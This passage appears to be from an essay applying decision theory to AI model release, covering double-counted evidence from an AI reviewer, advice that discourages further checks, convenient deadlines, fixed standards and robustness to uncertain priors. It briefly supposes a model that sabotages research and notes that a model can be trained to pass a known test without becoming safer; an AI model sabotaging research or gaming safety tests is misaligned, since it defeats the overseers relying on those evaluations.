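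This could easily happen with the quick test. Suppose a dangerous release would cause a loss of 1,000, so the company should release only if the chance of danger is below 0.5 percent. A clean result lowers the chance to 0.77 percent, which is not enough. The company then asks an AI reviewer, which reads the same transcripts and agrees with the test. If the company counts this as a second clean result, it will put the chance at 0.19 percent and release the model. Overall, its expected loss is 2.12 higher than if it had held the model back without a test. To avoid this mistake, it should check what each opinion is based on and count shared evidence only once.

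Iqbal and Rainforth give an exact condition for when more information can hurt someone who follows a fixed rule based on their beliefs. With two possible states, safe and dangerous, the rule's expected loss can be plotted as a curve against the probability of danger. More information never hurts, on average, if and only if the curve never falls below the straight line between any two of its points. The best possible rule always meets this condition. A company's rule fails it if the company releases a model whenever the chance of danger is below 1 percent, but the correct threshold is 0.5 percent. When the chance is 3 percent, the company correctly holds the model back, but a clean result lowers the chance to 0.77 percent and the company wrongly releases it.

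In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that Good's theorem may be false, and that the better advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. On their view, learning the answer before acting is rational only when it is a way of making the act depend on it.

### AI advice that discourages further checking

Even people who read evidence correctly can make worse decisions after receiving good advice, if the advice leads them to stop investigating. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model this in *Does AI Help or Harm?*. A decision-maker receives free advice from an AI, chooses how much further to investigate, and then acts. Investigation costs more the more it is expected to reduce uncertainty. The decision-maker maximises decision quality minus the cost of investigating, but Chen and colleagues measure only decision quality.

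In their smallest example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient whose condition is mild, unsuitable for treatment or severe.

| Condition | Probability | Payoff from treating |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | 1 |
| Unsuitable for treatment | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

Not treating has a payoff of 0. Without advice, the doctor orders some tests, and the expected quality of the decision is 0.364. If an AI identifies every severe case perfectly, the doctor treats those patients and stops testing the others, because most of them are unsuitable for treatment and finding the mild cases is no longer worth the cost. The expected quality falls by 17.6 percent, to 0.1 × 3, or 0.300.

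Whether advice can lower average decision quality depends on how quality varies with the decision-maker's starting belief, when they choose the best investigation for each belief. Advice replaces the starting belief with one of several others, whose average is the original belief. If quality is a convex function of belief, the average quality at the new beliefs is at least the quality at the original one, so no advice can lower the average. If the function is not convex, some advice will lower it. In the example, quality is 3 after the AI reports a severe case and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.300, compared with 0.364 at the original belief.

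Chen and colleagues prove that the function is always convex when there are two states. The running example has two states, safe and dangerous, so it avoids this problem. But a real model might be dangerous because people can misuse it or because it sabotages research, which makes at least three states. An AI reviewer that is good at finding misuse could lead a company to skip an investigation that would also have found sabotage.

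In the treatment example, the doctor is still better off with the advice, because the saving on tests is larger than the loss in quality. The loss is a problem mainly when someone else, such as patients or the public, bears the harm. The model shows that advice can lower quality, but not how often it does. In another example, with four categories of case, quality falls by only about 0.6 percent. The model also assumes that the decision-maker reasons perfectly, so it leaves out both overconfidence in AI and the habit of double-checking everything.

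Chen and colleagues recommend that audits of AI advice record follow-up tests and reviews as well as final decisions. A company could check whether its staff investigate less often when they have an AI reviewer. If they do, it could require a full check of a random sample of the models that the reviewer has cleared.

### Convenient deadlines

If the release date is movable and each week of delay loses 0.10, waiting eight weeks for the slow test is worth 1.90, before subtracting the price of the test. If the release team declares the date fixed and the release irreversible, the same test is worth nothing. That one change to the inputs makes the quick test look sufficient.

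Suppose the team bears a fifth of the harm from a dangerous release but all of the loss from a delay, so that even a flag from the quick test would not stop it from releasing the model. The team's own expected loss is 0.60 if it releases the model without a test and 1.05 if it waits for the slow test. A thin study that cannot stop the release would therefore suit the team, and its members may sincerely believe that the date cannot move.

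A company can check its own records for this. It should be suspicious if release dates often slip for product problems but never for safety tests, or if a date became fixed only after somebody proposed a longer study. The deadline entry should state what would happen if the date slipped by a month, and someone who does not gain from the release should approve the entry.

The company could also adopt a standard in advance instead of judging each case on its merits. Suppose half of its models are ordinary and half are high-stakes, and that a dangerous release would cause a loss of 100 for an ordinary model and 1,000 for a high-stakes one. Suppose also that only the quick test is available. The table compares the expected losses.

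| Policy | Ordinary models | High-stakes models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: always follow the quick test | 1.57 | 6.97 | 4.27 |
| Case by case, counting everyone's losses | 1.57 | 4.85 | 3.21 |
| Case by case, by a team that bears a fifth of the harm | 3.00 | 6.97 | 4.99 |

An impartial team does better than the rule because it holds back every high-stakes model, for which a clean result on the quick test is not enough to justify release. A self-interested team releases every ordinary model, so it does worse than the rule. The rule is better if the self-interested team would make more than about 60 percent of the decisions.

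People who rely on judgment can also consider evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the standard, and a developer can train a model to pass a known test without making it safer. The main advantages of a standard are that outsiders can check whether the developer followed it and that nobody has to reargue it under pressure a week before release.

A better rule can remove much of the disadvantage. In the example, a rule that holds back all high-stakes models and follows the quick test for the rest does as well as impartial judgment. Such a rule works only if the team cannot decide for itself which models count as high-stakes. When an exception is necessary, someone outside the team should approve it and record the reason.

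A regulator can fix the standard of evidence without fixing the whole study. Iqbal and Rainforth simulated trials of a drug that might help all patients or only some of them. The regulator chose in advance a statistical test that limits false approvals whatever the company decides midway. The company could still stop the trial or drop a group of patients after seeing early results. This flexibility raised the trial's expected value to the company from about €52 million to €58 million. A regulator of AI models could similarly fix the error rates it requires and let evaluators choose how to meet them.

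### Numbers nobody can supply

The most serious objection to the method is that nobody knows how likely a new kind of AI model is to be dangerous, or how much harm a catastrophe would do. On this view, a figure such as 3 percent only makes a guess look scientific. A company can also get almost any answer by adjusting these two numbers, because nobody can check them.

The company often does not need exact numbers to decide. With the original costs, the quick test is worth more than its price of 0.05 if the prior probability of danger is anywhere between 1.3 and 16 percent. People who disagree about whether that probability is 2 or 10 percent can therefore agree to run the test. Finding how far an input would have to move before the decision changed is called break-even analysis.

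When several inputs are uncertain, the company can look for a plan that does reasonably well across their whole range. The table shows the expected loss from four plans, including the cost of testing, assuming each week of delay costs 0.10.

| Chance of danger | Cost of a dangerous release | Release now | Follow the quick test | Wait for the slow test | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.57 | 4.95 |
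| 3% | 100 | 3.00 | 1.62 | 1.60 | 4.85 |
| 10% | 100 | 10.00 | 2.95 | 1.73 | 4.50 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10.00 | 3.04 | 1.75 | 4.95 |
| 3% | 1,000 | 30.00 | 7.02 | 2.14 | 4.85 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100.00 | 20.95 | 3.53 | 4.50 |

Waiting for the slow test is the best plan in every row except the first, where it is only 0.57 worse than releasing the model immediately. Every other plan is at least 3.9 worse than the best plan in at least one row. A company that can wait therefore does not have to decide which row is correct.

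Iskandar applies similar reasoning to the value of research. In a model of treatment for the side effects of chemotherapy, perfect information is worth £329 per patient under one set of assumptions. Iskandar combined three estimates of the treatment's effect with two estimates each of two other risks. Across these 12 combinations and all weighted averages of them, the value ranges from £84 to £514. Research that is worth doing only if the value exceeds £50 is therefore justified under all the assumptions, and with a threshold of £800 it is justified under none. With a threshold of £250, the answer depends on which assumptions are right, although the research would have seemed clearly justified based on the £329 figure alone.

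Analysts who check only a few named scenarios can miss part of the range. None of the 12 combinations gives a value above £349, but a mixture of two that favour different treatments gives the highest value, £514. At that mixture the treatments are equally good on average, so knowing which is better is especially useful.

This answer fails when the plausible range is so wide that no plan does well across it. With a 3 percent prior, waiting for the slow test is better than holding the model back only if a dangerous release would cost less than about 5,500. If some experts put the cost at 1,000 and others at 100,000, the calculation doesn't show which plan is better. It also assumes that the slow test misses only 2 percent of dangerous models, which may be another guess. Somebody must also choose the limits of the range, which will leave out any danger that nobody has thought of. Under a worst-case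 rule, the most extreme assumption, such as a catastrophe of unlimited cost, can determine the choice.

Some of the uncertainty about error costs is about values rather than facts. People may not know how to weigh a delayed medical advance against a small chance of disaster, and another safety test will not help them decide. London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, an agent should expect to gain by pausing to clarify its values before acting. Their result leaves out what is lost by pausing, so a company with a deadline would have to start clarifying its values before the test results arrive.
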